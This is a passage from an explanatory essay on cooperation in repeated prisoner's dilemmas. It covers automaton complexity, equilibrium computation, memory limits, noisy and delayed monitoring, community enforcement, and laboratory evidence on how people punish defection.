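They also rule out many of the equilibria that the folk theorems allow. In any equilibrium that survives, if one player makes the same move in two rounds, the other must also make the same move in both. The players therefore either match each other's moves in every round or make opposite moves in every round. This is because a player can avoid counting rounds by watching for a change in the other's behaviour. *Complexity Considerations* compares this to two parachutists who should jump after counts of 100 and 101. The second can skip counting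 and jump just after the first.

This rules out the lopsided pattern described earlier, in which Row cheats in every second round and Column always cooperates. Column could play its part with a single state, and Row would then cheat in every round. But constant defection also needs only one state and remains an equilibrium, so a preference for simplicity does not ensure that cooperation starts.

Rubinstein's original 1986 model was stricter, since it let players simplify their machines during the game. After the opening display, each player would remove the state it had just used, and the threat would disappear. Players keep only the states they use repeatedly. They must then either defect forever or take turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates. Turn-taking works because a player whose partner doesn't cooperate when expected keeps defecting until the partner does, which requires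 no extra state. With equal turns, each player averages 2 instead of 3.

Cooperation disappears if players also prefer to limit how much they monitor each other. *Complexity Considerations* includes an exercise, based on work by Banks and Sundaram, in which players also prefer fewer links between states. Each player ends up with only one link out of each state, so its next move cannot depend on what the other does. Neither can threaten to punish the other for defecting, so both defect in every round.

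These results depend heavily on which part of a strategy is burdensome. In *Finite Automata Play Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Information*, simulated evolution turned a population that often defected into one that cooperated. Cooperation broke down when the researchers penalised large machines. It did not break down when they penalised frequent switching between states, probably because players who are cooperating steadily do not need to switch. Remembering to retaliate takes a person almost no effort. But a firm that needs spare capacity to flood the market pays for that capacity every year, so Rubinstein's argument applies more strongly to the firm.

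Limited memory can also help players cooperate when a game has a fixed end. A player needs ten states to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, because it has to count the rounds. In a similar game in Rubinstein's textbook, where the first defection ends play, full cooperation is an equilibrium if the players have fewer states than there are rounds. Neyman showed in 1985 that near-complete cooperation is possible in long repeated prisoner's dilemmas even when players have enough states to count the rounds. The players begin with a sequence of moves that serves as a password, and remembering it uses up the states they would need for counting.

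Rubinstein doubts that this explains how people behave, because even people with plenty of time and talent would probably not defect immediately in a short game. The textbook suggests instead that reasoning backward from the last round is not part of ordinary human thinking.

### Finding an equilibrium

The worst credible punishment in the prisoner's dilemma is obvious, but in games with many moves the players may have to calculate it. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, found an efficient way to compute an equilibrium of a two-player repeated game in which players care about their average payoff. The method builds on the folk theorem and uses each player's minimax payoff as the threat. With two players, finding that punishment means solving a zero-sum game, which computers can do quickly.

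With three or more players, the general problem is probably intractable. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, first showed that the worst punishment can be very hard to find. In their example, two players each choose a point on a network and one of three colours for it. The third player wins by guessing one of the points, or if the colours clash because the two gave the same point different colours or neighbouring points the same colour. To hold the third player to the lowest possible payoff, the other two must know how to colour the whole network without a clash, a famously hard problem.

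Borgs and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium that does not require the worst punishment is no easier in general. They took a two-player game and added a third player, who picks one of the two and names a different move that player could have made. The chosen player then gives the third whatever that move would have added to the chosen player's payoff. The third player can gain unless the first two are in a one-round equilibrium. A method for solving the repeated three-player game would therefore also find equilibria of two-player one-round games, for which computer scientists believe no efficient general method exists.

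The result also means that in games with three or more players, it is not always in a player's interest to use an efficient general-purpose learning rule, such as a no-regret rule, when everyone else does.

These results are about arbitrary games, and many simple games avoid the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, universal defection is clearly both the one-round equilibrium and the worst punishment. Borgs and colleagues also showed that the worst punishment is easy to approximate when there are few possible moves and payoffs depend only on how many players choose each one. *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (Roth, Balcan and colleagues, 2010) gives an efficient method for finding approximate equilibria with any number of players, provided that they move in turn. A group deciding whether to keep a simple agreement will probably find it easier to calculate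 a punishment than to agree on what counts as breaking the agreement.

### Does a longer memory help?

Press and Dyson, who discovered extortion strategies, also proved that a player gains nothing by remembering more rounds than the other player takes into account. Cooperation could still become more common if everyone in a population had a longer memory.

Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, studied players who respond to the other player's last few moves. The paper calculates how forgiving such players can be while still making defection against them unprofitable, assuming future payoffs count as much as present ones. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player who remembers one round can cooperate up to two-thirds of the time after a defection. A player who counts defections over two rounds can cooperate up to five-sixths of the time after one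 defection and two-thirds after two. A longer memory therefore lets a player respond more mildly to a single defection.

Glynatsi and colleagues then simulated populations that began with players who always defected. Players tended to copy others who earned more, and new strategies occasionally appeared at random. Cooperation increased as memory grew from one round to three, but only if players could respond to the order of the other's moves. If they could only count how often the other had cooperated, longer memory made almost no difference. Order may matter because a defection followed by cooperation looks like a corrected lapse, while a defection after cooperation may be the first of several.

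A player who remembers only a fixed number of the other's recent moves cannot use grim trigger, because a defection is forgotten once the other has cooperated for long enough. *Limits of correlation* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) describes finite automata and bounded recall, meaning memory of only the most recent rounds, as the two most common models of limited complexity. A finite automaton can play grim trigger with a single bit, because it can keep a record of the defection forever.

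Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, found that longer memory also promotes cooperation when people interact with their neighbours in a network. This advantage depends on long relationships, since short ones provide little history to use. Players who remembered their own moves as well as the other's cooperated more readily when mistakes were rare and relationships long; otherwise, it was better to remember only the other's moves. Sun and colleagues' conditions for cooperation assume that payoffs only slightly affect whom people copy, so the results may not apply to populations that quickly adopt the most successful strategy.

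Neither model penalizes players for using more memory. There are 16 deterministic strategies that look back one round and 65,536 that look back two, so a learner with a longer memory has far more strategies to explore. A player can avoid this by compressing the past into a single number. Rubinstein describes a model by Smale in which players remember only a kind of average of past payoffs and can still reach full cooperation. Hauert and Stenull's Adaptor similarly uses a running score. Both examples suggest that a small, well-chosen summary of the past can be enough.

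### Can people remember who cooperated?

In *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* (2011), Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues tested whether people remember enough to use strategies such as tit for tat. They showed 216 participants the names and photographs of 5, 10 or 15 simulated partners, who cooperated or defected at random in each round. Participants earned 0.05 euros each time they correctly recalled a partner's last move.

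Participants misremembered whether a partner had cooperated or defected 9.5 per cent of the time with 5 partners, 22.5 per cent with 10 and 24 per cent with 15. Since a guess is right half the time, those with 10 or 15 partners seem to have been guessing on nearly half the questions. Seeing even one other partner between a partner's move and the question about it doubled the error rate. Participants remembered defections no better than cooperation.

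Stevens and colleagues then simulated populations whose members forgot at the rates measured in the experiment. Each simulation began with nine strategies and continued until one had taken over. Constant defection won 83 per cent of the simulations and grim trigger won the rest, but only 6.2 per cent of interactions at the end involved cooperation. With the lower error rates from the five-partner groups, cooperation rose only to 12.8 per cent.

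Grim trigger did comparatively well because forgetful players soon started punishing each other. In these ten-round games, two grim-trigger players cooperated throughout only if each correctly remembered the other's last move all nine times. The chance of this is about 17 per cent with an error rate of 9.5 per cent, and about 1 per cent with an error rate of 22.5 per cent.

The simulations probably exaggerate how much forgetting would harm grim trigger. They represented it as a memory-one strategy, so players had to recall a new move in every round and could make a new mistake each time. A player could instead keep a mental list of partners who have ever defected, adding each partner at most once. The experiment is stronger evidence against tit for tat, which requires an up-to-date memory of every partner.

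People may also choose strategies that suit their memory. In an experiment by Milinski and Wedekind, described by Stevens and colleagues, half the participants did a memory task between rounds. Those without the task seemed to use a strategy based on the previous two rounds, while those with it used a simpler one resembling tit for tat. Stevens and colleagues suggest that people might also sort partners into types or form general impressions of them over several meetings, which would be closer to adaptive learning than to a fixed rule.

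Firms and governments can keep written records and often have only a few rivals, so forgetting is a much smaller problem for them. They are more likely to be unsure whether a rival has defected.

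## What happens when defections are seen late, wrongly or without a culprit?

The threat of permanent punishment doesn't lower the players' payoffs as long as nobody defects. But if players sometimes defect by accident, two grim-trigger players will eventually start punishing each other and never stop.

### One accidental defection

Suppose two players both mean to cooperate, but each defects by accident with probability ε in any round. Both cooperate in a given round with probability (1−ε)², so the first accident comes after 1/(1−(1−ε)²) rounds on average. That is about 50 rounds if ε is 1 per cent and about 10 if it is 5 per cent.

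Accidents barely affect grim trigger's power to deter, but they reduce the players' payoffs. With accidents included, the earlier comparison gives a threshold of δ ≥ 1/(3(1−ε)²), which is 0.34 at an error rate of 1 per cent and 0.37 at 5 per cent, against 0.33 without errors. At δ = 0.9, a pair using grim trigger can expect 26.8 each with 1 per cent errors and 20.1 with 5 per cent, compared with 30 without errors.

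Under grim trigger, errors hurt patient players more because they care more about the long punishment that follows the first accident. With 1 per cent errors, the average discounted payoff per round falls from 2.68 at δ = 0.9 to 1.67 at δ = 0.99 and 1.09 at δ = 0.999. Mailath and Morris (2005), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, point out that under noisy signals, grim-trigger payoffs fall to those of mutual defection as players become patient.

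Other strategies respond to the same accident differently. In the table, Row defects by mistake in round 1 and nobody errs again.

| Round | Grim trigger | Tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row defects | Row defects | Row defects |
| 2 | Both defect | Column defects | Both defect |
| 3 | Both defect | Row defects | Both cooperate |
| 4 | Both defect | Column defects | Both cooperate |

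After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating until the one whose turn it is to cooperate defects by accident. Both then defect permanently. With 1 per cent errors, cooperation collapses after about 150 rounds on average, so tit for tat only delays the collapse. If players also cooperate by accident, the pair moves among all four outcomes and averages a payoff of 2.

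Generous tit for tat ends the feud by chance. A player using it always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates with probability g after a defection. An accident is then followed by an average of (1−g)/g retaliations, or two if g is 1/3. If g is too high, the other player gains by cheating deliberately. By the earlier condition for facing a player who reacts to the last move, cooperating does at least as well as cheating only if 3δ(1−g) ≥ 1. At δ = 0.9, a player can therefore forgive up to 63 per cent of defections without making cheating the better choice.

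| Long-run average payoff | 1% errors | 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Tit for tat** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Generous tit for tat, g = 1/3** | 2.94 | 2.73 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 2.94 | 2.74 |

### Punishing on a noisy result

So far both players have seen every move, including accidental ones. Firms in a cartel often see only the market price, which may be low because a rival has secretly produced too much or because customers are buying less. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel could survive this uncertainty. The firms restrict their output until the price falls below an agreed trigger price. They then produce the one-round equilibrium output for a fixed time, whatever the price, and afterwards return to the restricted output.

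In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm can work out that none has. Each price war starts because demand happened to be low. The firms must still carry out the punishment, because if they excused low prices whenever they believed each other innocent, secret overproduction would become profitable. They also cannot punish only a suspected firm, since they all sell at the same price.

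The prisoner's dilemma with a public signal shows how long the punishment should last. Suppose the players cannot see each other's moves, but both see a signal that is bad with probability p if both cooperate and q if one of them cheats. After a bad signal, both defect for L rounds and then cooperate again. Let X be the extra value of being in the cooperative phase, compared with defecting forever. Each cooperative round earns 2 more than mutual defection, and a bad signal costs the players a share 1−δᴸ of X, so

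X = 2 + δX − δp(1−δᴸ)X.

Cheating gains 1 now and raises the chance of punishment by q−p. It is therefore unprofitable if

δ(q−p)(1−δᴸ)X ≥ 1.

Solving the first equation for X and substituting gives

δ + δ² + ... + δᴸ ≥ 1/(2q−3p).

With p = 0.1, q = 0.4 and δ = 0.9, the left side has to reach 2.

| Length of punishment | Deters cheating? | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | No | – |
| 3 rounds | Yes | 2.61 |
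| 10 rounds | Yes | 2.26 |
| Permanent | Yes | 2.05 |

The best punishment is the shortest one that deters defection, because every extra round punishes players who did nothing wrong. Even with three-round punishments, the pair spends 3 rounds in every 13 in punishment. If 2q is no greater than 3p, no punishment of this kind deters defection, however long it lasts and however patient the players are.

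When the punishment is just long enough to deter cheating, the average payoff is 3 − 1/(q/p − 1). This does not depend on the discount factor, so greater patience cannot recover what the players lose to false alarms. The loss depends on q/p, which is how many times more likely a bad signal is after cheating than after cooperation. Players may therefore do better by punishing only after very bad signals. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.15, they need six-round punishments but average 2.84. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a general limit of this type, in which patience, the precision of monitoring and the variability of payoffs together determine how strong the incentive to cooperate can be.

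In Green and Porter's model, price wars hold a cartel together. Economists had tended to see a sudden fall in prices followed by a recovery as a sign that a cartel had collapsed and re-formed, and some concluded that regulators need not intervene in such industries. Green and Porter give an example in which the weekly price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger and each war lasts ten weeks, so a war breaks out about once a year. Those figures are close to Porter's estimates for American railways in the 1880s.

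### When each player sees something different

Firms that see the same public signal at least know when to start and stop a price war. Under private monitoring, each player gets a separate signal and does not know what the other saw. A shop that loses customers may suspect its rival of a secret discount, while the rival notices nothing unusual.

When players misread each other's moves independently, grim trigger fails even if misreadings are rare. Suppose each player misreads the other's move 1 per cent of the time and both start by using grim trigger. If Column sees a defection in round 1, Column should conclude that the signal was wrong, because Row's strategy requires cooperation in that round, and that Row has very probably seen Column cooperate and will keep cooperating. At δ = 0.9, ignoring the signal is worth about 27 to Column and punishing about 13. Column therefore ignores it, but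 if players ignore such signals, they can defect in round 1 without being punished.

Mailath and Morris describe a remedy by Tadashi Sekiguchi. Before the first round, each player secretly chooses at random between grim trigger and constant defection. A bad signal is then believable evidence that the other player chose constant defection, so punishing becomes worthwhile. The simple version works only if δ is not too close to 1.

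Mailath and Morris studied a milder problem, in which the players nearly always see the same signal. Suppose Row sees a bad signal, starts defecting, and then sees a long run of good signals. In some games, a good signal is more likely when one player defects than when both do. Each good signal then makes it more likely that Column missed the bad one and is still cooperating. Row eventually becomes confident enough of this to prefer cooperating again, which grim trigger forbids.

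Waiting for a second bad signal before punishing does not solve the problem. After many good signals and one bad one, Row is supposed to keep cooperating. But over so many rounds, Column has probably seen a stray bad signal that Row did not. If so, the bad signal Row just saw is Column's second, and Column is about to defect.

In general, Mailath and Morris found that once private signals are varied enough, equilibria break down if an early signal can affect play indefinitely. Strict equilibria survive if play depends only on the last few signals, because the players have very probably seen the same recent signals. Grim trigger is easy to follow because a player has to remember only a single bit, but this is a weakness here because the player can never erase that bit.

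Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used strategies that make each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting at every point, so neither has to guess what the other saw. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, named this kind of equilibrium "belief-free".

Suppose, for example, that two players use generous tit for tat with δ = 0.9, and each misreads the other's move 5 per cent of the time. Each always cooperates after seeing cooperation, and cooperates 59 per cent of the time after seeing a defection. A real defection then lowers the chance that the other player cooperates in the next round by 37 percentage points. That cooperation is worth 3, or 2.7 after discounting, so the defector expects to lose exactly the 1 it gained. Neither player can do better than follow the rule, whatever the other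 has seen. They cooperate in about 97 per cent of rounds, with an average payoff of 2.93. If they misread 20 per cent of moves, they must forgive less, and their average payoff falls to 2.61. Above about 31 per cent, no degree of forgiveness deters defection.

Ely and Välimäki proved that patient players with sufficiently accurate signals can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minimax floor in the prisoner's dilemma. But an indifferent player has no positive reason to punish at exactly the right rate, and Mailath and Morris remark that such equilibria are hard to interpret as coordination. Ely and colleagues also found that in other games the method usually falls short of a folk theorem, even as the noise vanishes.

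Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved the far more general result that the folk theorem holds for almost all two-player games if each player can receive a sufficiently wide range of signals, even without messages or a shared random device. Private monitoring therefore does not rule out cooperation between very patient players, though the theorem gives no reason to expect real players to find the strategies. Talking is a more practical solution, and Mailath and Morris take their own results as evidence of its importance.

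### Late news

A signal may also be accurate but arrive K rounds late. A defector can then collect a payoff of 4 in each of K+1 rounds before grim trigger takes effect, so cooperation requires δᴷ⁺¹ ≥ 1/3. The minimum δ rises from 0.33 with no delay to 0.58 with a delay of one round and 0.76 with three. At δ = 0.9, the threat still works with a delay of nine rounds but not ten, so a party that could hide AI development for long enough would defeat a threat of this kind.

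*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2013) shows how to adapt any equilibrium, including forgiving ones, to delays. If news takes at most K rounds to arrive, the players treat the game as K+1 separate games played in turn. With a maximum delay of two rounds, rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on form one game, and by round 4 both players know what happened in round 1. Each game therefore has no delay, but its consecutive rounds are three apart in the original game, so its effective discount factor is δ³.

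The method needs a time stamp on each piece of news, so that players know which round it refers to, and an upper limit on the delay. If news can take arbitrarily long or never arrive, a player cannot be sure what the other knows, and the difficulties of private monitoring return. Even then, Fudenberg and colleagues obtained folk theorems for two players whose signals are nearly perfect when they arrive, and for players who can send each other messages after every round.

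### Groups without a culprit

In a large group, a victim may know that someone cheated but have no way to find that person again. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied people who meet a new partner in every round and know only what has happened to them. They can still sustain cooperation by extending grim trigger to the whole community. Anyone who meets a defector defects against every later partner. Those partners then do the same, and defection spreads until it reaches the original cheat.

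In *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, Camera and Gioffré (2014) describe how defection spreads through a group. The number of defectors can at most double each round, but it never falls, so a single defection eventually reaches everyone. In a group of four, this takes two and a half rounds on average. Until then, the first defector can exploit people who are still cooperating, so the minimum δ that sustains cooperation is higher. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it rises from 0.33 in a pair to about 0.54 in this group.

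The harder problem is to get the victims to punish. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that someone who has just met the first defector knows that hardly anyone else is affected, and may prefer to go on cooperating to slow the spread. In a group of four, slowing the spread is not worth a payoff loss of 1, but in a large group of very patient players it can be. Kandori's solution requires that players lose a lot by cooperating with a defector, and this loss has to become implausibly large as the group grows.

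Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved the problem by making punishment milder. In Pei's account, everyone sees the same random number after each round, and with a certain probability it triggers an amnesty that returns the whole group to cooperation. The players set this probability so that the punishment is only just enough to deter a first defection. Once defection has begun to spread, one more defector makes less difference, so a victim does better by punishing than by holding back. Patient players can do without the random number by splitting the game into interleaved games, as in the case of delays, but here the split serves to make the future count for less.

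Amnesties also help the group recover from occasional accidents, since each outbreak of defection ends. They work less well if a few members always defect. After an amnesty, a player who has met many defectors may believe the group is full of them and see no point in cooperating.

Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, studied cooperation when errors are common. In their model, a partnership always fails if either partner defects, and sometimes fails by bad luck even when both cooperate. Players can see a new partner's record of successes and failures, but not who was to blame. If partners never settle for one outcome when both prefer another, the community does best by making a player a permanent outcast with some probability after each failure.

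With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a 5 per cent failure rate, their formula gives a community average of at most 2.77. By the formula derived earlier, a fixed pair with the same signals could average 2.95. If more than one honest partnership in nine fails, the community cannot cooperate at all, though a pair could still average about 2.88 at that threshold. Failures lower a community's average more because a cooperator who meets an outcast defects in self-defence, and the resulting failure may make that cooperator an outcast too.

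Better records help a great deal. Kandori also shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each person carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the group updates it systematically.

### Learners and noise

One bad round need not end cooperation for a learner, because it changes the learner's estimates only slightly. For example, a Q-learner with δ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.05 that has settled into win-stay, lose-shift with its partner values cooperating at 30 and defecting at 29.2 after a round of mutual cooperation. If the partner then defects by accident, the learner's estimate for cooperating falls to 29.76, so it will still cooperate the next time it follows a round of mutual cooperation. About four such accidents, with hardly any normal cooperation between them, would change its choice, but one would be enough if the learning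 rate were 0.2.

A low learning rate therefore protects cooperation from noise, but it also makes learning slow. Doubling the random variation in payoffs roughly quadruples the number of rounds a learner needs to tell which of two moves is better. A learner that reacts little to an accidental defection will also be slow to notice when a reliable partner begins to cheat. Learners also add noise themselves, because their partners can't tell an exploratory defection from any other.

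A Bayesian player can weigh a defection against the partner's whole record. Suppose the player starts by thinking it equally likely that the partner is a cooperator who defects by accident 1 per cent of the time or a defector who cooperates by accident 20 per cent of the time. If the partner cooperates once and then defects, the chance that it is a cooperator falls to about 6 per cent. If the partner cooperates ten times before defecting, the odds are still more than 100,000 to one in favour of its being a cooperator. An accidental defection is therefore much more dangerous early in a relationship. This reasoning assumes that the partner never changes type, so a player who relies on it will forgive several defections before noticing that a cooperator has become a defector.

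Players may also have only noisy information about the game itself. In *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games*, Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020) studied players who do not know some fact that affects them and learn about it only through noisy private signals. They proved a folk theorem for almost all patterns of signals, with equilibria in which the fact becomes common knowledge in the long run. Their players follow equilibrium strategies from the start, so the theorem does not extend to Q-learners or others who learn by trial and error.

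## Do people and cartels punish forever, or do they adapt?

People in laboratory experiments seldom stop cooperating permanently after a single defection, but once both players have defected, they rarely cooperate again. Experience mostly changes whether they cooperate at the start of a new relationship. Cartels, whose members can talk to each other, have punished for limited periods or argued about whether anyone cheated.

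### Creating a repeated game in the laboratory

Laboratory games continue after each round with a known probability, which serves as δ. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978, but their subjects played only one repeated game with each set of conditions, against a programmed opponent. The future seemed to matter little to these subjects, as first-round cooperation rose from 19 per cent at δ = 0.105 to only 36 per cent at δ = 0.895.

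Later experimenters had people play many repeated games, with a new partner each time. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó also ran games with a fixed end for comparison. He used large groups and arranged the pairings so that nobody could influence how a future partner played, even indirectly.

Subjects respond much more strongly to δ after practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 subjects from 15 studies and used them to predict cooperation under Roth and Murnighan's payoffs. Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases predicted first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in a subject's first game, but from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth.

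### When experience leads to cooperation

In 2011, Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each. A later comparison of people with Q-learners used the same payoffs, including the same three values of R. The table shows how often subjects cooperated in the first round of a game. "Low risk" means δ is above the strategic-risk threshold, which allows for an even chance that the other player always defects.

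| R | δ | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? | Low risk? | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | No | No | 34% | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | Yes | No | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.5 | Yes | No | 54% | 19% |
| 40 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 57% | 39% |
| 48 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes | 57% | 85% |

Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell from 29 per cent in the earliest games to about 6 per cent in games that began after 110 rounds of play. Where it was an equilibrium but a risky one, it fell from 31 to 22 per cent. In the low-risk games it rose from 47 to 71 per cent, but in three of the nine sessions subjects cooperated less in the last game than in the first. Only the conditions in the last row, where both δ and the reward were high, reliably produced high cooperation.

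Subjects also responded to recent experience. Those whose previous partner had opened with cooperation were more likely to open the same way with the next one, by as much as 34 percentage points in one treatment. In most treatments, a long previous game also made them more likely to open with cooperation, though by less. Subjects seem to have revised their estimates of how many others cooperate and how long games last.

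### Which strategies do people choose?

In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had subjects write down a complete strategy that then played for them. Most people chose constant defection, tit for tat or grim trigger, so at least some people will commit to permanent punishment when asked to plan ahead.

The alternative is to infer strategies from ordinary play. The researcher lists candidate strategies, assumes that each subject sticks to one apart from occasional errors, and estimates the share of subjects using each one by finding the shares that make the observed moves most likely. When Dal Bó and Fréchette applied this method to their 2011 data, constant defection and tit for tat accounted for 80 per cent of experienced play, and grim trigger's share was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Other studies using the method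 have found more grim trigger. The estimates are fragile because tit for tat and grim trigger look identical until someone defects, and games in the 2011 experiment lasted about two rounds on average at δ = 0.5 and just over four at δ = 0.75.

### Play with accidental defections

Games with errors give more opportunity to see how people respond to defection. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran an experiment with 384 subjects in which the computer reversed each intended move with a fixed probability, usually 1/8. Subjects saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. After each round, the chance of another was 7/8. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

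Ordinary grim trigger would do badly here. Errors are so common that when two players both mean to cooperate, at least one will defect by accident in about one round out of four, and the average game lasts eight rounds. A more lenient version of grim trigger waits for two consecutive rounds with a defection before punishing forever. Two players using it would go about 22 rounds on average before accidental defections set off the punishment.

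Subjects were lenient in this way. In the three high-error treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated 63 to 77 per cent of the time immediately after a partner's first defection, against 13 to 42 per cent in comparable games without errors. They were also somewhat more forgiving. After cooperation had broken down and they had started to punish, they returned to cooperating in 18 to 33 per cent of the following rounds, against 6 to 28 per cent without errors.

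The most common cooperative strategies were to punish for one or two rounds after two defections, or to punish permanently after two or three, as in lenient versions of grim trigger. An estimated 65 per cent of subjects based their choices on more than the previous round, compared with 28 per cent in games without errors. Few used tit for tat or win-stay, lose-shift, even in the treatment designed to make win-stay, lose-shift an equilibrium.

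Overall, subjects cooperated 49 to 61 per cent of the time in those three treatments and 32 per cent in the one where constant defection was the only equilibrium. Only heavy noise lowered cooperation. With the highest benefit from cooperating, the cooperation rate was 78 per cent without errors, 82 per cent with an error rate of 1/16 and 59 per cent with 1/8. Many subjects kept defecting even where it paid poorly, which Fudenberg and colleagues take as a sign that these subjects were still learning. Colin Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications.

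### The case for semi-grim behaviour

In *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, Breitmoser (2013) questioned whether people follow strategies such as grim trigger and tit for tat. He reanalysed four experiments in which players' choices were implemented without errors. On average, people cooperated about 90 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 10 per cent after mutual defection, and 30 per cent after a one-sided defection, whether they had defected or been the victim. Breitmoser called this pattern "semi-grim".

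In *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022) found the same result in 12 experiments with almost 145,000 decisions. The table compares three fixed strategies with the paper's averages for the second half of each session, when subjects had some experience.

| Chance of cooperating after | People | Grim trigger | Tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
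|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual cooperation** | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Being cheated** | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Cheating** | 38% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| **Mutual defection** | 4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The second row is hard to reconcile with the usual estimates. All three strategies defect after being cheated, as does constant defection, yet people cooperated a third of the time. A mixture of these strategies could produce that figure only with a great many errors. Unconditional cooperators could also produce it, but the same estimates find very few of them.

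The averages could still come from a mixture of people who each behave consistently, so Backhaus and Breitmoser looked at individuals. Of 448 experienced subjects who had been cheated at least five times, only 141 (31 per cent) responded consistently enough to rule out a coin toss. The test is not strong, because a subject cheated exactly five times could pass only by responding the same way every time, which a tit-for-tat player who made a mistake one time in ten would do only 59 per cent of the time. But the share who passed is well below even that.

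They then compared statistical models. The best simple one divided people into defectors, strong cooperators and cautious cooperators. Both kinds of cooperator play semi-grim after the first round and differ only in how likely they are to cooperate in that round. This model fitted the data better than any of 1,046 combinations of fixed strategies, including some in which people switched strategy between games.

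The same data can support both accounts. Suppose two semi-grim players each cooperate 30 per cent of the time after one has cheated the other. In the next round, both defect 49 per cent of the time, as two grim-trigger players would. The victim defects and the cheat cooperates 21 per cent of the time, as two tit-for-tat players would. In another 21 per cent of cases the victim cooperates and is cheated again, and in 9 per cent both cooperate. In a short game with one such incident, each player's record therefore resembles some fixed strategy. Researchers who fit only fixed strategies will assign the player to the closest one and count any later departures as errors.

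Much of the dispute is about what to count as an error. The usual method assumes that people make mistakes equally often after every history. If they make more mistakes when the last round was confusing, a grim-trigger player who often makes mistakes after being cheated is hard to tell from someone who randomises. Backhaus and Breitmoser tested their method on simulated groups with fixed strategies and evenly spread errors. It mistook them for semi-grim players less than 2 per cent of the time, but this does not rule out uneven errors.

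When subjects write down their strategies, the results favour grim trigger and tit for tat. But Backhaus and Breitmoser argue that someone who commits to one strategy for many games spreads the risk over all of them, and may choose differently from someone deciding round by round. When experimenters have let subjects specify probabilities instead of definite moves, most have done so, though their strategies became less random over time, so some of the randomness may come from inexperience. Semi-grim seems to describe average play better, but it remains unclear whether individuals really randomise or are just unsure what to do.

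Either way, the averages imply that punishment is uncertain at first and then close to permanent. When one player defects, a pair has about a 23 per cent chance of restoring mutual cooperation before both defect, based on the experienced subjects' figures. Once both have defected, returning to mutual cooperation takes about 60 rounds on average, far longer than a typical laboratory game. These estimates are rough, and because the averages include habitual defectors, two cooperators would probably recover sooner.

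### Learning whether to trust

In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder built a model in which experience affects only how people play the first round of each new game. After that, everyone plays the same semi-grim rule, regardless of the payoffs, the value of δ or their experience in earlier games.

Players start out slightly more likely to open with cooperation in games further above the strategic-risk threshold. After each game, a player becomes more likely to repeat their opening move if they earned more over the whole game than they would have from constant mutual defection, and less likely if they earned less.

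With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.8, the estimated model gives a new player a 53 per cent chance of cooperating in the first round. After a game with five rounds of mutual cooperation, that chance rises to 74 per cent for the next game. If the partner cheats in the first round and both then defect, it falls only to 51 per cent. If the player is the one who cheats first and both then defect, it falls to 46 per cent, because the opening defection paid off. One good relationship therefore affects later cooperation much more than one betrayal by a partner, at least when games last long enough.

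Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder fitted the model to data from 161 laboratory sessions with 2,612 participants, and tested its predictions on sessions left out of the fitting. Its prediction errors were 73 per cent smaller than those from guessing the average cooperation rate, about the same reduction as the best machine-learning method achieved. It did better than machine learning on kinds of games it had not been fitted to. Extending the learning to play after the first round did not improve the predictions, and models in which people learned which fixed strategy to use did worse.

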